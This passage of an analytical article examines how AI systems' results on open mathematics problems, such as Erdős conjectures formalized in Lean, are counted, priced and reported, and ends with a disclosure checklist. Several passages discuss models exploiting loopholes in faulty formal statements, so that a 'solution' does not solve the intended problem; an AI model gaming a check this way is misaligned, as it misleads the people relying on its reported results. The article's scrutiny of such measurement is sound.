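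A correction of two to five points hardly changes anyone's view of the model, but it is enough to affect a ranking. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes Lean proofs, scored 66 on the same set. If Claude Opus 5 had proved all three weakened statements and AlphaProof Nexus none of them, the corrected order would be reversed, 65 to 66. A list of which statements each system proved would settle this. (Each of the two systems ran only once, so chance could reverse such a small lead as well.)

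The 14 faults are a minimum, since the audit could find only faults that its methods can detect. They also may not be spread evenly over the set. Research statements are harder to write correctly than test lemmas, and if all 14 faults were among the 50 research statements, they would affect 28% of those statements.

Unprovable statements matter most when a benchmark is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost everything. The four in this set account for one in eight of the failures of a model that scores 68, 40% of the failures of a model that scores 90, and all the failures of a model that scores 96, the highest possible score. A model that scores 90 seems to fail twice as often as one that scores 95, but without the four unprovable statements, it has six failures and the other has one.

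The weakened statements add to the uncertainty in high scores. A model that scores 93 has proved all but three of the 96 provable statements. Its corrected score is 100% if the three it missed were the weakened ones, and 97% if all three were sound. We therefore can't tell from the raw score whether the model failed on any sound statement. On PutnamBench, faulty wording may account for both remaining failures.

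When success rates are low, easy statements distort them more than impossible ones do. If models score 2% or 3% on a benchmark of open problems, a few statements that are impossible to prove make no noticeable difference, but a single trivial one can account for a large part of the score.

### Nine results from AlphaProof Nexus

Scores on open problems also depend on what counts as one problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems". The agent had attempted every Erdős statement then in Google DeepMind's Lean collection, and after each success the team's experts checked that the Lean version matched the original conjecture.

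*FrontierMath Erdős* counts the results again. The nine Lean statements cover seven problems, because two of the problems account for two statements each. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven (Problems 26, 125, 152 and 846). It resolved the other three (Problems 12, 138 and 741) only in part or in some versions.

The count drops from nine to four when the unit is a complete problem rather than a statement. This differs from the drop from 63 to 13 in the Aletheia run, because none of the nine results is a trivial solution and the paper's own table marks which ones are variants. The rate of 2.5%, nine out of 353 statements, is correct. Dividing four problems by 353 statements would mix the two units, because the 353 also include parts and variants.

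The agent's result on Problem 125 holds under both readings of the question. The problem concerns the sums a + b, where a uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b uses only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive density. The agent first answered this for exact density, so the project changed the wording to lower density, and the agent then showed that the lower density is zero. This second result is stronger because it also rules out a positive exact density. If the share of numbers below N that are such sums keeps falling back toward zero as N grows, it cannot approach a positive limit.

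Tsoukalas and colleagues also describe a misreading that is not among the nine. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, the team stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it works. If the team had not written to Green, it could have recorded the problem as solved when the agent had only solved the wrong version.

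The quoted cost, like a success count without a total, leaves out the failures. Each of the nine proofs cost a few hundred dollars to find, but Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this figure excludes the search through the other statements. The agent attempted about 39 statements for every one it resolved. If each failure cost as much as a success, each result cost over $10,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the agent kept working on the failures until it reached its limit.

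### Choosing and checking the questions first

Bloom has criticized the use of his website as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and many had received little attention before he listed them. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. When he had to choose between readings of a problem, he usually took the hardest. He also tried to make sure that no solution would immediately give another. (The three conjectures about coloring the plane are an exception, since a proof of one would disprove the other two and a single discovery would count three times.)

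Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In the first evaluation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Astra had also disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, but at a cost of $405, so this did not count toward its score.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems, or 7%. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The further results suggest that the score of two was not due to luck. Astra resolved Problems 74 and 126 on every completed attempt, always for less than $300, while every solution to the other three cost more than $300.

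The advance checks are essential when the success rate is this low. Suppose a model solves 3% of the sound conjectures, and one of the 68 has a loophole that the model finds 90% of the time. The formula above then gives 31% as the expected share of its correct solutions that exploit the loophole. Epoch AI acknowledged in its announcement that the 18 statements its own software had written could still contain errors, and said it was looking for more experts to review them.

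Another check is to read the solutions. Problem 1 concerns sets of n positive integers in which different subsets always have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed positive multiple of $2^n$. The powers of two give 0.5 times $2^n$, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22 times $2^n$. Astra proved that for any positive multiple, however small, there are sets with arbitrarily large n whose largest number is below that multiple of $2^n$. This refutes the conjecture in the sense Erdős meant, because it does not rely on a small or degenerate case. Bloom wrote an informal account of each of the five solutions, so other mathematicians can compare them with the intended problems without reading Lean.

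Requiring proofs in Lean distorts the score in the other direction, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. The 3% may therefore understate how often Astra could solve a conjecture.

By 29 October 2026, the *FrontierMath Erdős* website listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI. These solutions came from the benchmark run, Epoch AI's additional attempts and everyone else's work, with different budgets and an unknown number of failures, so 25% should not be read as a success rate. In the second First Proof round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, so 70% is not the success rate of any one system.

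### What a report should disclose

Most evidence about AI and open problems is less detailed than these studies. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that reports often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In an early attempt to count failures, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems.

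In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many. A success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

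In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 problems and said it had given the model about 4,000, a rate of 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. They also note that 42% of the 372 had a complete Lean proof, which is about 4% of the 4,000. On 10 October, four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

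The risk from that varies by problem. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement of one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition, so there is little room for a mistake. If 2% of the release's 4,000 statements had a loophole and the model found 90% of them, 72 of the 372 solutions, almost a fifth, would not solve the intended problem. The 2% is invented, but ruling it out would require an audit of the statements.

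A report on a large run should therefore include:

- **The full list of problems attempted.** It should be fixed before the run, with the source of each wording and any definitions that the model received.
- **The exact statement behind each claimed solution.** Moalla and colleagues do this for the eight open problems that their system settled, and say that it proved two of them only after they had corrected the statements. A reader can count eight or six.
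- **The number of answers left after each step.** That means how many the filter kept, how many the graders could mark, and how many were technically correct, meaningfully correct and new.
- **All attempts and their total cost.** This includes failed attempts, the time that people spent on checking, and any help they gave the model.
- **The result for each problem.** With this, others can recalculate the score when someone finds a faulty statement.
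- **The proofs themselves.** Tsoukalas and colleagues reported proofs of 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, but *OEIS Open* (2026) found only 38 in the public release.

On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published the breakdown of their 200 graded answers. They note that people who claim AI speeds up research usually count the successes but not the hours spent checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. Someone writing a short announcement has no room for all of this, but could still say that the agent attempted 700 problems listed as open, answered 13 of them as intended, and found five apparently new solutions.
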